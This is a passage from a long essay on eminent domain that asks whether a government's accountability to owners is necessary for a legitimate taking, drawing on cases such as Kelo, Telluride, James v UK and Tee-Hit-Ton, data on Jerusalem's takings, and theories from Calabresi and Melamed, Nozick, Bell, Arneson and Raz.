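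The 20 households in the example of the town could all vote but lost every time, which shows that a vote is not sufficient to make a taking legitimate. Someone who thinks accountability is sufficient can reply that the government isn't accountable to these households, because they have no real chance of reversing its decisions. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that having a vote is different from being owed an account.

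It also leaves open how much chance of winning an owner must have. A right to win would be a right to refuse, and that would abolish eminent domain. A workable standard would probably have to consider how a group fares over many decisions, or whether a court will hear its case when voters ignore it. These problems don't undermine the claim that accountability is *necessary* for legitimacy. A government that takes from people it can safely ignore may lack legitimacy because they cannot hold it to account.

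### Narrowing public use

Under either dissent in *Kelo*, the owners would have kept their homes. Thomas would have returned to the literal reading of public use, which covers roads and railways but not private offices. O'Connor would also have allowed the taking of land whose present use does serious harm, but Kelo's and Dery's well-kept houses harmed nobody. Carpenter and Ross wanted a ban on taking land for private development.

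These rules do less for the people Thomas was worried about. O'Connor still accepted *Berman*, partly because 64.3 per cent of the dwellings in that part of Washington were beyond repair. Her rule protects owners who can afford to maintain their houses but leaves slum residents as exposed as before. Thomas's rule would have stopped the transfer to developers in Washington. But some of the worst takings he listed were for public works projects that destroyed mostly minority neighbourhoods in St Paul and Baltimore, and his rule would generally allow such takings because governments usually own their public works.

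A stricter limit on one power may also push officials towards another, as Sperow's article warned. Alabama banned takings for economic development soon after *Kelo*. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of Eminent Domain* (2011) includes testimony about Montgomery from David Beito, a historian who chaired the Commission's advisory committee in the state. He said the city would declare a building a nuisance, demolish it and bill the owner, who had no right to compensation. In April 2010 it demolished Karen Jones's family home because the porch was in disrepair. The city had posted its warnings to her grandmother, who died in 1989, and her uncle, who died in 2000. It then charged Jones more than $1,200 while denying that she was the owner. Beito's committee saw a map of one year's demolitions, most of which were in the city's most heavily Black areas.

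### Keeping the power and improving its use

Byrne would keep the public use doctrine as it is. He argues that old cities have to assemble land from many small owners to compete for employers, and that without eminent domain, large projects and their jobs go to open fields on the edge of town, far from the urban poor. He also doubts that courts can draw a principled line between good purposes and bad ones. He thinks low-income residents would do better with stronger procedures before a government can take a home, and with compensation that covers the loss of a community as well as the market price. In his testimony he also proposed minimum payments for tenants, who may get nothing when a city condemns their building.

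Better procedures might have helped some of the *Kelo* owners. Eleven of the 15 properties were on a vaguely planned parcel, and the city's lawyer could only suggest to the Supreme Court that it might become parking. Officials would have struggled to justify that parcel if they had been required to defend each one to its owners before an independent examiner. More generous compensation would have changed less for the owners, because they were not asking for a higher price. It would have mattered more to the tenants, who made up about two-thirds of Fort Trumbull's households and had no home to sell.

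Heriot pointed out that the additional steps in procedural remedies can make it harder for the poorest and least educated owners to fight back, because they have the most trouble following complicated procedures and paying lawyers. Byrne also proposed changing the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, so that residents could challenge a condemnation for its unequal effect without proving a racist motive. Residents of Mount Holly, New Jersey, most of them nonwhite, had brought such a claim against a redevelopment plan, and a settlement was near when the commissioners wrote their statements. Thernstrom expected the Supreme Court to reject such claims, but it accepted them in a 2015 Texas case. These claims would have been little use to the *Kelo* owners, whose complaint had nothing to do with race.

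### Letting the neighbourhood vote

In *Land Assembly Districts* (2008), the law professors Michael Heller and Rick Hills proposed that the owners in an area vote on whether to sell all of it. A developer or a city would have to make an offer that a majority accepted, and the owners would share the price. An owner who disliked the deal could take the ordinary condemnation price instead, but she could not keep her land if the majority voted to sell. If the majority refused, everyone would keep their land.

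Letting neighbours vote on whether to sell is attractive because those who vote for a sale give up their own houses too. Owners who can refuse as a group can also bargain for part of the value created by joining their plots, while no single owner can hold up the rest.

It is hard to say how Fort Trumbull's owners would have voted. Most sold, but to a buyer that could take their land anyway, so their sales are poor evidence of what they would have chosen if free to refuse. They might have held out for a better offer or rejected the plan. But if they had voted for it, Kelo and Dery would have lost their homes through their neighbours' decision instead of the council's, and might have had even less chance of winning in court.

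A vote of owners would also have left out most of the people who lived there. Landlords could have voted to sell their tenants' homes, and tenants were also a majority in the average area that Carpenter and Ross studied. Giving tenants a vote would protect them, but it would let people who own no land decide whether their neighbours may sell. Whoever draws the boundary also has considerable power, since a planner who expects to lose the vote on one street can add two streets where people are keen to leave.

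## What of owners who have no vote in the government that takes their land?

Governments sometimes take land from people who can't vote for them. A Canadian who owns a cottage in Maine obeys the state's laws and pays its property tax, but she can't vote for its legislature or governor. If forced transfers are legitimate only within a shared political community, Maine may take a strip of garden from her American neighbor but not from her.

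American law treats the two neighbours alike. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that a Russian shipping company could claim just compensation for contracts the US government had taken over, because the Fifth Amendment protects friendly foreigners as well as citizens. The Canadian can dispute the price in the same court as her neighbour and rely on the same limits on the government's power to take land.

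### Foreign owners and the price of having no vote

In *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights suggested that a foreigner may deserve better treatment than a citizen, though the case itself did not involve foreigners. The trustees of the Duke of Westminster's family owned about 2,000 houses in Belgravia, an expensive part of London. Many of the occupants held long leases, which gave them a house for a period such as 99 years in return for a capital sum and a low rent. When a lease ended, the landlord got the house back, along with every improvement the tenants had paid for. The Leasehold Reform Act 1967 let these tenants buy out their landlord without his consent. Under one of its pricing rules, a tenant paid roughly the value of the site and nothing for the building, because Parliament thought that tenants had already paid for the building through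 the original price and a lifetime of repairs.

The trustees complained about 80 of these sales. They relied on the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to take property in the public interest, subject to its own law and to "the general principles of international law". They argued that international law requires prompt, adequate and effective compensation when a state takes property, so they should have received the full price.

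The judges ruled against the trustees because those principles had developed to protect foreigners and did not cover what a state does to its own nationals. Governments had said the same when they negotiated the protocol. For nationals, the Convention normally requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, but a state may pay less than the full market price when it is pursuing economic reform or social justice.

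They had also objected that this reading discriminated by nationality. The Court replied with two reasons why a state carrying out a social reform might owe foreigners more. Foreigners are "more vulnerable to domestic legislation", because they will generally not have helped elect the people who wrote it or been consulted about it. There may also be good reason to ask nationals to bear a greater burden in the public interest.

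The first reason resembles the protection argument, that someone whom politics doesn't protect needs more protection from the law. The second is closer to Michelman's reciprocity. A British landlord who loses by one reform may gain from the next, while a foreigner who owns one house in London is less likely to get anything back.

This passage concerns a hypothetical owner, since all four trustees were British and one of them, the Duke, had a seat in the House of Lords. The judges also said only that there "may well be" good grounds for the distinction. Still, their approach is hard to square with the claim that accountability is necessary. They concluded from the foreigner's lack of a say that the state might have to pay her more, not that it had no right to take her house. If the lack of a vote removed that right, higher compensation would not restore it.

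A defender of the accountability argument could borrow a reply from Locke, who thought that anyone who owns land under a government, including a foreigner, tacitly consents to its laws. The Canadian would then have consented by choosing to buy in Maine. But by the same reasoning, owners under a dictator would have consented to whatever he did with their land. The reply also gives no reason to pay the Canadian more than her neighbour.

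The defender could say instead that courts are enough to make a taker accountable, and that the Canadian shares a legal community with Maine even if she doesn't share a political one. The Strasbourg court, for example, provides this kind of accountability by letting an owner bring a foreign government before judges from many countries. The judges in *James* pointed out that without it, a foreigner would have had to ask her own government to take up the complaint through diplomatic channels. This reply seems right, but a defender who makes it must give up step 3, the claim that accountability exists only within a shared political community.

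The strongest reply is that people who do vote protect the Canadian by defending their own interests. John Hart Ely called this "virtual representation". If Maine has to take strips from ten gardens and nine belong to voters, those nine owners have good reason to insist on a fair price and a sensible route, and a rule that treats all ten alike protects the Canadian as well. She would be in a much worse position if the state took land only from foreigners. On this view, legitimacy still depends on a shared political community, but an owner can benefit from that community without being a member. Any taking from an outsider should then be judged by how many members stand to lose in the same way.

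### Taking land beyond the town's border

In Telluride, an expensive ski resort in Colorado, no voter stood to lose any land. The town wanted the Valley Floor, 572 acres of meadow outside its boundary at the entrance to its valley. The owner was a company belonging to Neal Blue, a San Diego defence contractor who had tried for two decades to get approval to build there.

According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Town of Telluride v. San Miguel Valley Corp* (2008), Telluride's residents had set aside a fifth of the town's revenue for years to buy the land. They then themselves proposed and passed an ordinance to condemn it for open space and parks, and the town went to court in March 2004.

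Blue could not vote Telluride's officials out, so he turned to the state legislature, which was already considering a bill to stop towns from passing condemned land to private developers. His company's lobbyists got an amendment added that barred towns from taking land outside their borders for parks, open space or views unless both the owner and the local government where the land lay agreed. Ostrow (2009), in *Minority Interests, Majority Politics*, points out that the amendment applied from 1 January 2004, just early enough to cover Telluride's lawsuit.

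The trial judge struck the amendment down. In December 2005 town officials and Blue reached a compromise. Blue would build 22 houses on 64 acres, build 15 homes for the town's lower-paid workers, give land for a school and a hospital, and protect the remaining 91 per cent from development. The town council and the county commissioners supported the deal, but the voters rejected it.

Only the price remained to be decided. According to *Telluride's Tale of Eminent Domain, Home Rule, and Retroactivity* (Collins 2009), the valuation trial moved to a neighbouring county that was much more favourable to the owner. The town had last offered $26 million, and the jury awarded $50 million, the company's own valuation. Residents and rich second-home owners raised the missing $24 million in under three months. The town also had to pay almost $2.8 million for the company's legal costs and fees, because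 Colorado requires this when the verdict exceeds the town's last offer by 30 per cent or more.

In June 2008 the state's supreme court upheld the taking. Colorado's constitution gives towns with their own charters, called home rule towns, the power to condemn land "within or without" their limits, and the majority read this as covering any lawful local public purpose. It held that the legislature could not abolish by statute a power that the constitution had granted. Justice Allison Eid dissented, pointing out that the same part of the constitution lets a town's ordinances override state law only inside the town's territory.

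If Telluride's voters had been the only people Blue could appeal to, this would look like a group of outsiders helping themselves to his land. But Telluride exists inside Colorado, and the state gave him several checks on the town:

- The trial judge considered his company's claim that the town's real aim was to block development, and found no evidence of bad faith.
- A jury from outside the town's own county set the price.
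- The legislature listened to him, and although it can't ban such takings, it can still regulate how towns carry them out.
- Colorado's voters can amend the constitution and take the power away.

The regulation point could matter a good deal in a different case. Justice Nathaniel Coats, who agreed with the result, stressed that the law failed because it required the owner's consent, and that a right to take property only with its owner's permission isn't eminent domain. A law that required only the consent of the local government where the land lies might survive, though no court has said so. Such a law would give a say to officials who answer to the people living around the land, but it would not have helped Blue, because his own county sided with the town.

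Telluride therefore supports a version of step 3 in which the shared community can be a larger body that governs both the taker and the owner, as long as it can control the taker. The town and Blue were both subject to Colorado's legislature, courts and constitution. Blue was based in California and probably had no vote in Colorado either, yet he had more influence there than the nine owners in New London ever had in Connecticut. Money and good lobbyists helped him more than membership did, and an outsider without either would have had only the judge and jury to rely on.

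Ostrow was mainly concerned about a different group of outsiders, the people who might have lived on the Valley Floor. The 15 homes for workers would have gone to people who mostly couldn't vote in Telluride because they couldn't afford to live there. She argues that homeowners dominate politics in small towns, while well-organised interests such as developers do better in state capitals. She therefore doesn't claim that states are always fair, but she thinks they are better placed to weigh the interests on both sides of a town's border.

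In her second example, the city of Golden, near Denver, tried to condemn a site outside its borders to stop a digital television tower that would serve the whole Denver area. Most of the people who wanted the signal could not vote in Golden, but they could vote for Congress, the larger body, which stepped in and approved the tower.

Towns can also take land from each other. In *City of Lafayette v. Town of Erie* (2018), the Colorado Court of Appeals applied the Telluride ruling to a city that wanted a neighbouring town's land as a green buffer, and held that a buffer could be a valid public purpose even when the land belonged to another town. When one elected government takes land from another, each can say that it answers to its own voters, so accountability to voters is no ground for favouring either.

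An obvious remedy is to give outside owners a vote. Mountain Village, just above Telluride, has done this since it became a town in 1995, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that it is still the only town in Colorado to let non-resident property owners vote in its local elections. But the rule covers only people who own property inside the town, so it would not have helped an owner whose land lay just beyond the boundary. It also means that full-time residents could be outvoted by people who mostly live elsewhere, for example when the residents need a school more than a ski lift.

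### How much power a government can have over people who can't vote

The US Constitution doesn't require a town to let everyone it governs vote. *Regulation Without Representation*, a 1980 law journal note, discusses *Holt Civic Club v. City of Tuscaloosa* (1978), a Supreme Court case from Alabama. State law extended Tuscaloosa's police and sanitary rules, criminal court jurisdiction and business licensing three miles past the city limits, where residents had no vote in city elections. Seven of them and a local civic club sued. The Court ruled that they had no constitutional right to vote in a city they didn't live in. At that time, 35 states gave their cities some powers outside city limits.

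Tuscaloosa, however, could not zone its neighbours' land, tax their property by value or take it by eminent domain. In other cases, courts protected the right to vote where a government's power over people was nearly complete. In 1970 the Supreme Court made Maryland give the vote to people who lived on the grounds of a federal research centre, because they paid the state's taxes, were subject to its criminal law and sent their children to its schools. In 1975 a federal appeals court found that South Dakota had violated the right to vote by giving officials of some counties total power over neighbouring counties whose residents could not vote for them.

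This suggests a rough principle that the more of someone's life a government controls, the stronger her claim to a vote in it. Telluride controlled almost nothing in Neal Blue's life except one piece of land, which it took once. A foreign owner of a holiday cottage is in much the same position. The principle would explain why many people find takings from such owners tolerable but may feel differently about a government that rules a whole population without letting it vote.

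For decades, residents of Washington, DC, had no vote in the government that could take their land. Congress abolished the city's elected government in 1874 and put it under commissioners chosen by the president. Residents could not vote for president until 1964, had no delegate in the House until 1971 and got an elected mayor and council only in 1975. The delegate still cannot vote when the House passes a law. When the Supreme Court decided *Berman v. Parker* in 1954, the people about to lose their homes and shops had no vote for any of the officials responsible. A congressman from South Carolina could vote to clear a district of Washington and answer only to voters in South Carolina.

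In explaining why they deferred to the legislature, the justices called it the main guardian of the public's needs, whether Congress was legislating for Washington or a state for its own people. They did not take into account that Washington's residents, unlike a state's voters, could not remove their legislators. By the reasoning in *James*, those residents should have had more protection from judges than other Americans, but they got the same.

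Few people will mind that the accountability argument condemns the clearance, but the same conclusion is harder to accept for everything else the government took in Washington during that century. Rock Creek Park, for example, exists partly because Congress authorised the taking of land for it in 1890. A defender can point out that the claim concerns only better-use transfers, which move land to a more profitable owner. The clearance was such a transfer, since much of the land went to private developers, but a park that stays public is not. This distinction matches a common intuition that private gain needs a stronger justification, though some people will find it odd that a park can be legitimate without accountability while a shopping street can't.

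In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), decided less than three months after *Berman*, the Supreme Court gave no protection to people with even less influence. The Tee-Hit-Ton were a Tlingit clan of 60 to 70 people in south-east Alaska. They claimed a large area of forest and water that their ancestors had used for generations. In 1951 the federal government sold the timber on part of it to a company, and the clan sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Alaska was then a territory whose only delegate in Congress could not vote.

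The justices ruled against the clan, with three dissenting. The majority held that unless Congress had formally recognised Native people's ownership by treaty or statute, their long occupation of land gave them only permission to stay, which the government could end at any time without paying. Congress had not recognised the Tee-Hit-Ton's ownership, so any payment to them depended on Congress's generosity.

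The clan was hurt by the taker's power to decide whether they had owned anything. An owner in New London could at least rely on the city to admit that the house was hers. The Court did not base its decision on the clan's lack of a vote, which may not have been the main cause of their loss. But compensation, which the judges in *James* offered as a substitute for a vote, was worth nothing to people whose ownership the government refused to recognise, and the clan had no vote in the only body that could recognise it.

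Congress settled the wider dispute in 1971, when it gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars in return for dropping all their claims. Alaska had been a state since 1959 and so had two senators, which fits the view that representation protects people. But oil companies had also found a huge field on the Arctic coast and could not easily build a pipeline until it was clear who owned the land along the route. Without the oil companies, the settlement might have come much later.

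### Land under military occupation

An occupying army is the clearest case of a taker that isn't accountable to the owners. Its soldiers and orders come from another country, and the inhabitants can't vote it out or, in most cases, challenge it in an independent court. If a shared political community ever matters to the legitimacy of a taking, it should matter here.

International law treats an occupying power differently from an ordinary government. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which set out the laws of war on land, require an occupying power to respect private property and forbid it to confiscate that property. Its army may demand goods and services from the inhabitants, but only for its own needs and in proportion to what the area can supply, and it must pay or give a receipt. The occupying power must also respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so.

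Confiscation here means taking without payment, which leaves open whether an occupier may take land for public works and pay for it. Lawyers disagree about this, and much of the case law comes from Israel's Supreme Court, which hears complaints from Palestinians in the West Bank. In 1979 the court ordered the army to return private land it had requisitioned near Nablus for the Israeli settlement of Elon Moreh, because the real purpose wasn't military. In 1983 the court allowed the army to take land for a network of roads, reasoning that a military commander may not use occupied land to pursue his own country's economic or social interests, but that the roads would serve the local population. Critics doubt that Palestinians were the main beneficiaries.

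An ordinary city may take a house because someone else will make more valuable use of the land, but an occupier may not do so for the benefit of its own people, even if it pays. Whatever one thinks of how the court applied this principle, it is the best legal support I know of for the accountability argument, because it forbids such transfers by a ruler that shares no political community with the owners.

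This support is qualified. The law limits the purposes for which an occupier may take land, but it doesn't ban every taking. It may also have a rationale other than accountability. An occupation begins with force and is supposed to be temporary, so the rules may exist to stop armies from profiting by conquest or making permanent changes before a peace treaty. If so, they would apply just as strictly to an occupier that held fair elections for a local council.

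The rule also depends on who counts as an owner, as it did for the Tee-Hit-Ton. After the Elon Moreh judgment, Israel's government relied less on requisitioning private land for settlements and more on declaring land to be state property, which it could do where villagers lacked formal proof of ownership.

### Takings in Jerusalem

Israel captured East Jerusalem from Jordan in 1967 and annexed it. Most countries don't recognise the annexation, and the International Court of Justice regards the area as occupied, but Israel governs it as part of its capital and applies Israeli law there, including the ordinary law of eminent domain. One elected city council therefore takes land from both Jews and Palestinians, who are subject to the same procedures and have the same right to market compensation.

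Levine-Schnur, who counted New York City's takings, also studied takings by Jerusalem's municipality from 1990 to 2014. She and her assistants coded every notice they could trace, which came to 3,448 takings for 369 projects. All of them were for roads, parks or public buildings such as schools, so the question of private profit doesn't arise. She used land records, city files and maps to work out who had owned each piece of land, then determined whether the new use would benefit a Palestinian neighbourhood, a Jewish neighbourhood or the city as a whole. Jews and Palestinians in Jerusalem live almost entirely apart, so it was usually clear whom a new playground would serve.

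The table below gives her estimates, with the shares of the city's land added for comparison. The first row covers Palestinian owners and neighbourhoods, the second covers private Jewish and church owners and Jewish neighbourhoods, and the third covers citywide projects and land the state already held.

| | Share of the city's land owned | Share of the land taken | Share of the land taken that served them |
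|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Jewish (with churches as owners) | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| State or whole city | 66% | 57% | 56% |

Private Palestinian owners gave up far more land than their neighbourhoods got back in local uses, while the reverse was true for Jewish owners. Jewish owners lost little partly because the state owns about nine-tenths of the land in Jewish Jerusalem. Palestinian owners lost about a third more than their share of the city's land, which is a real difference but much smaller than the gap between 38 and 4 suggests. Some of the land now counted as the state's may have belonged to Palestinians before the government took it in the 1970s to build Jewish neighbourhoods. The study didn't cover those takings.

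The evidence on benefits is stronger. Palestinian neighbourhoods hold about 36 per cent of the city's land and 37 per cent of its people, but they got 24 per cent of the land that the city took for neighbourhood use, two-thirds of a proportionate share. Most of what they got was for roads, and only 6 per cent was for parks and other open spaces, compared with 37 per cent in Jewish neighbourhoods. City officials have admitted a shortage of playgrounds and primary schools in Palestinian areas.

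They denied any bias. When Levine-Schnur showed them her results, they brought out aerial photographs and asked where else she would have put the roads. The minutes she read record no intention to harm Palestinians, and mostly record no discussion.

### What the Jerusalem pattern can show about votes

Most adult Palestinians in East Jerusalem can vote in city elections, so these figures do not simply show the result of taking land from people who can't vote. They are permanent residents rather than citizens, and Israeli law lets residents vote for the council and the mayor but not for the national parliament. Since 1967 nearly all of them have refused to vote, and turnout has been around 1 per cent. By the time of the study no Palestinian had ever sat on the council, whose members also make up the commission that takes the land.

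How much the boycott matters depends on which account of accountability one accepts. On the protection argument, judges have less reason to help a group that could have defended itself at the polls, and Palestinians, who are more than a third of the city's population, could have elected a substantial bloc of councillors. But many Palestinians see voting as an acceptance of Israel's rule over the city, and they dispute that its political community has any right to include them. Kant's argument doesn't obviously help either side, since he thought that neighbours may compel one another to enter a common constitution, but hardly meant that one of them could impose its own by conquest.

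For Palestinian residents of East Jerusalem, lacking a national vote may matter more than not using their local one. In 1967 Israel stopped settling and registering land titles there, when only about 27 per cent of the land in Palestinian areas had been registered or was partway through the process, compared with 84 per cent in the Jewish west. The decision was national policy, and these residents had no vote for the politicians who made it.

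Levine-Schnur found that the use of taken land differed according to whether its ownership was registered. About 38 per cent of the registered Palestinian land the city took served Palestinian neighbourhoods. None of the unregistered land it took in Palestinian areas did; three-quarters went to citywide projects and a quarter to Jewish neighbourhoods. Unregistered land was also the most likely to go to citywide uses after controlling for the size of each taking and whether it was for a road. She attributes this to officials finding it easier to take land when nobody can prove they own it, because the taking seems to harm no one and few people can object or claim payment.

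This comparison comes closer than any other in the study to isolating a cause. Whether a plot was registered depended largely on how far Jordanian surveyors had got when the war interrupted them, so registered and unregistered owners were probably alike in most other ways. Both groups had the same voting rights and generally did not use them. The gap between them therefore points to an effect of title, and is not evidence about the effect of voting. The comparison also covers only land that the city took. Unregistered land made up about 26 per cent of Jerusalem but only 19 per cent of the land taken, so the figures don't show that lacking registration made a taking more likely.

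Isolating the effect of a vote would require comparing neighbourhoods that differ in their political rights and little else. Jerusalem doesn't offer that comparison, because its Palestinian and Jewish neighbourhoods differ in almost everything that might influence a planner. Residential land in Palestinian areas costs about 55 per cent as much as in Jewish areas, so it is cheaper to take. The state owns a great deal of land in Jewish areas, which the city can use for schools and parks without taking private land. Hills may have determined the routes of some roads, and the study could not control for them. Above all, the two groups are on opposite sides of a national conflict, and a council controlled by one might neglect the other even if every Palestinian voted. Palestinians would then be a persistent minority of the kind Christiano described.

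Levine-Schnur also argues that a judge who reviews one taking at a time finds nothing wrong, because the road has a public purpose and the owner has a right to payment. The pattern appears only when somebody adds up hundreds of takings. She would make the city publish who loses land and who benefits from each taking, and study the effect on each community and the alternatives before it goes ahead. A court could use that information on behalf of people who don't vote. New York's procedure, which provides hearings and findings for each project separately, would not allow that.

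## Could full payment or a good result make up for a lack of accountability?

Elections and hearings protect some owners much better than others, and some owners have no vote. Someone who sees accountability as only one ground for legitimacy among several might therefore think that, if the taker pays the owner properly or the project is worthwhile, it matters less whether the taker answers to anybody.

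Full payment means the least an owner could receive and be no worse off by her own reckoning. Suppose a widow's house would sell for $250,000, but she would not part with it for less than $320,000 because she raised her children there. Full payment would be $320,000, but American law counts $250,000 as just compensation. FindLaw's reference work on law and economics points out that the right to refuse a sale exists largely to protect this personal value. *Taking Compensation Private* (Bell and Parchomovsky 2007) calls compensation the only meaningful limit left on takings and criticizes the law for stopping at the market price.

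A city council might take the house for the full $320,000 it is worth or for only $250,000. A company might do the same, but the owner cannot vote out its managers, and no court will review its decision. The difficult case of the four is the one where the company pays in full.

### A council that pays in full, and one that doesn't

The council that pays $320,000 is the least troubling case. The widow hears the council's reasons, can challenge it in court and ends up no worse off by her own measure. She may still object, as Susette Kelo did, that she never wanted to sell, but no system with eminent domain can satisfy that objection.

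The council that pays $250,000 does what American law normally requires. If full payment were necessary for legitimacy, many takings by elected governments would be illegitimate, including takings for roads and schools. Defenders of these takings usually answer with some version of Michelman's reciprocity argument, which fails for owners who lose every time.

Israeli planning law allows cities to underpay owners. According to Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky, in *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?*, a city may take up to 40 per cent of a parcel for local roads, parks, schools and similar uses without paying. If it takes 45 per cent, it pays for only 5 per cent. The official reasoning is that the new road or park makes the owner's remaining land more valuable, but the increase would have to be large to cover the loss. An owner with 1,000 square metres worth $1,000 each, who loses 400 of them,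 needs the other 600 to rise to about $1,667 each to break even.

An elected parliament made this rule and can repeal it, which gives the rule a better claim to the owner's obedience than it would have if an occupying army had imposed it. Whether that claim is good enough probably depends on how evenly the losses fall. Stern treats due process, public use and compensation as safeguards against three separate dangers, and asks when an emergency or a shortage of money can excuse a government for falling short on them. If he is right that the dangers are separate, neither hearings nor compensation can simply make up for a lack of the other.

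### A company that takes and underpays

Hardly anyone would defend the company that takes the house for $250,000. It is in the same position as the neighbour at Mrs Dery's door. Yet the law allows adverse possession, which looks even worse. A trespasser who openly occupies someone else's land for long enough, often ten years or more, becomes its owner and pays nothing.

*Private Takings* (Bell 2009) discusses the property scholar Lee Anne Fennell's proposal to use adverse possession deliberately to move land to people who value it much more. Fennell would even require trespassers to prove that they knew the land wasn't theirs. American courts, by contrast, mostly use the doctrine to protect people who made an honest mistake about a boundary, and they tend to reject claims from trespassers who acted in bad faith.

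Adverse possession is therefore a poor counterexample to the accountability argument. The owner has years to go to court and have the trespasser removed, so she loses the land only if she doesn't use this right of refusal in that time. The widow has no such right against the company.

### Paying without answering

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides the framework for the case in favour of the company that pays in full. Under a property rule, nobody can take what an owner has without agreeing a price with her. Under a liability rule, somebody can take or destroy it by paying a value that "some organ of the state" sets. A property rule can protect a house against private buyers while a liability rule protects the same house against the government.

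Liability rules are also common outside eminent domain. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has to pay damages, although the pedestrian never agreed to the price. Calabresi and Melamed explain that requiring drivers to bargain beforehand with everyone they might hit would be so expensive that it would stop many worthwhile activities. Drivers are not elected, and nobody thinks that electing them would make the payment more legitimate. The pedestrian needs a competent and neutral court to set the damages.

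The case for a forced sale in Calabresi and Melamed's example of eminent domain doesn't depend on the buyer being elected either. A thousand people own a tract called Guidacres, which is worth $8 million to them and $10 million to a nearby town that wants a park there. Owners who hold out for more money can block the sale, and forcing them to sell at a price set by somebody else solves the problem. A private company that could charge for admission to the park would face the same problem, and a forced sale would solve it in the same way.

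Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended very strong property rights, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people should not be free to cross one another's boundaries whenever they pay full compensation. He gave two main reasons against allowing this generally. Allowing some acts, such as breaking people's arms, would make everybody afraid, and nobody would compensate those who were never attacked. Full compensation also leaves the whole gain with the person who crosses the boundary. If the company pays the widow exactly $320,000 for a site worth $400,000 to it, it keeps the whole $80,000 difference, whereas in a voluntary sale she could have bargained for some of it.

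Nozick was more willing to allow a boundary crossing with compensation where prior agreement was impossible or very expensive, as when nobody can know in advance whom a risky activity will injure. The widow's case is different, because the company knows whom to ask and she has said no. Her refusal may be a bargaining tactic, which would count as a cost of negotiation, but if it is sincere, no agreement is possible.

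Nozick's theory of the state supports the company's case a little more. He describes a private protection agency that grows until it dominates a territory. It may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods if it compensates them for the disadvantage. The outsiders never voted for the agency, so Nozick evidently thought that compensation could sometimes substitute for consent. But the agency restricts them to protect its clients from danger, and that reason wouldn't justify taking a house to build a hotel.

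Bell goes further than Nozick and proposes that private parties should be able to take property themselves, but only when the taker would be the better owner, for reasons of efficiency or justice, and a bargaining problem such as holdouts is blocking an ordinary sale. If the law then makes the taker pay what the property is worth to its present owner, only someone who values it more will want to take it.

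He thinks this works better with companies than with governments, because companies spend their own money. When Detroit cleared the Poletown neighbourhood for a General Motors factory in the early 1980s, acquiring the land cost more than $200 million, and the company paid roughly five per cent of that. If General Motors had had to pay the full cost, it might well have built elsewhere.

Bell's scheme for assembling land borrows from the rules on company takeovers:

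- The would-be taker publishes the area and a uniform scale of prices 180 days in advance.
- The area must have at least a minimum number of owners, perhaps 20, with nobody holding more than, say, 15 per cent of the total value.
- Rival bidders can offer more for the same land, and a higher bid restarts the clock.
- Before forcing anyone to sell, the taker must buy about 51 per cent of the land and of the built-up area voluntarily.
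- Owners who then have to sell can demand an appraisal.

Several of these protections are stronger than anything the Utica owner had, but the scheme doesn't guarantee full payment in the widow's sense. The people who refuse to sell include those who most want to stay, yet a uniform scale pays them the price their more willing neighbours accepted. If the widow asks for an appraisal, a stranger again estimates what her house is worth to her. Early sellers may also accept a poor price because they expect the company to reach 51 per cent without them.

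### Judging the taker by results

Richard Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) defends a view that would excuse the company even if it paid a little less than full payment. He argues that democratic procedures are just only to the extent that they tend to produce just results, and that we can judge those results without referring to democracy. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power regardless of how well they use it. His view implies that the wise but unelected governor, whom Kant would reject, does not wrong the owners.

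Arneson can still favour elections in almost every real country, because they usually produce better results than the alternatives. He can also condemn an elected government that keeps taking from the same neighbourhood, since he need not treat its majority as a justification. But his position requires the results to be just, not only profitable. Calabresi and Melamed point out that what people will pay for something depends partly on how rich they are, so the company's $400,000 valuation of the widow's site may reflect only that it has more money than she does.

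In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different account of how authority could be justified without elections. He argues that authority over someone is normally justified if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgement. A patient may do better by following her doctor's instructions about medicines than by working out the doses herself, and she doesn't need to have voted for the doctor.

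Suppose the widow's town needs a hospital and her land is the only suitable site. Like everyone else, she has some reason to help, but she can't easily tell whether the site is necessary or how much of the burden she should fairly bear. On Raz's account, a body that answers these questions more reliably than she does could have authority over her, whoever appointed it.

If the company only wants to build more expensive flats, Raz's account gives much less support. A developer's larger profit is not obviously a reason for *her* to move, so an order to leave doesn't help her act on her own reasons. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is a clear example, and choosing to stay in a family home is at least close to it.

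Judging a taking by its results also requires knowing what the results were. People know about the disappointing results in New London and New York City because courts, journalists and researchers could get the records. A taker that answers to nobody can announce that its projects have succeeded, and the widow would have no way to check.

### Who decides that the payment is full?

A similar problem affects the price. Calabresi and Melamed imagine an owner called Taney, who says his land is worth $12,000 to him after several neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money or sentimentally attached to the place, and an honest valuer can't be sure which. We ordinarily judge that a price is high enough by whether the owner accepts it, and a forced sale removes that test.

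Bell and Parchomovsky suggested letting the owner name her own price. The government could take the property only at that price. If it declined, she would pay property tax based on that price and could not later sell for less. The tax discourages exaggeration, but it also means that an owner with little money can't afford to name the price at which she would be willing to leave. Somebody would also still have to make the government respect the price she names.

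Suppose instead that an official valuer consistently sets prices ten per cent too low. Over 100 houses worth $320,000 each to their owners, the taker gains $3.2 million at the owners' expense. Each owner who complains will look like Taney. Someone has to compare the awards with voluntary sales to discover the bias, and someone has to be able to overrule or replace the valuer to end it. The neutral price-setter in the liability rule therefore needs to be accountable even if the taker doesn't. Otherwise, the widow's position would be uncomfortably close to that of the Tee-Hit-Ton, whose taker also decided how much their claim was worth.

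An accurate price may also not be enough if the wrong party pays it. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, responds to economists who would abolish compensation and let owners insure themselves against takings as they do against fires. The article gives the example of a man who takes a carton of milk from a shop without paying. A sympathetic bystander pays the shopkeeper, who therefore loses nothing, but the man has still taken the milk wrongfully, and an insurance payment wouldn't change that either.

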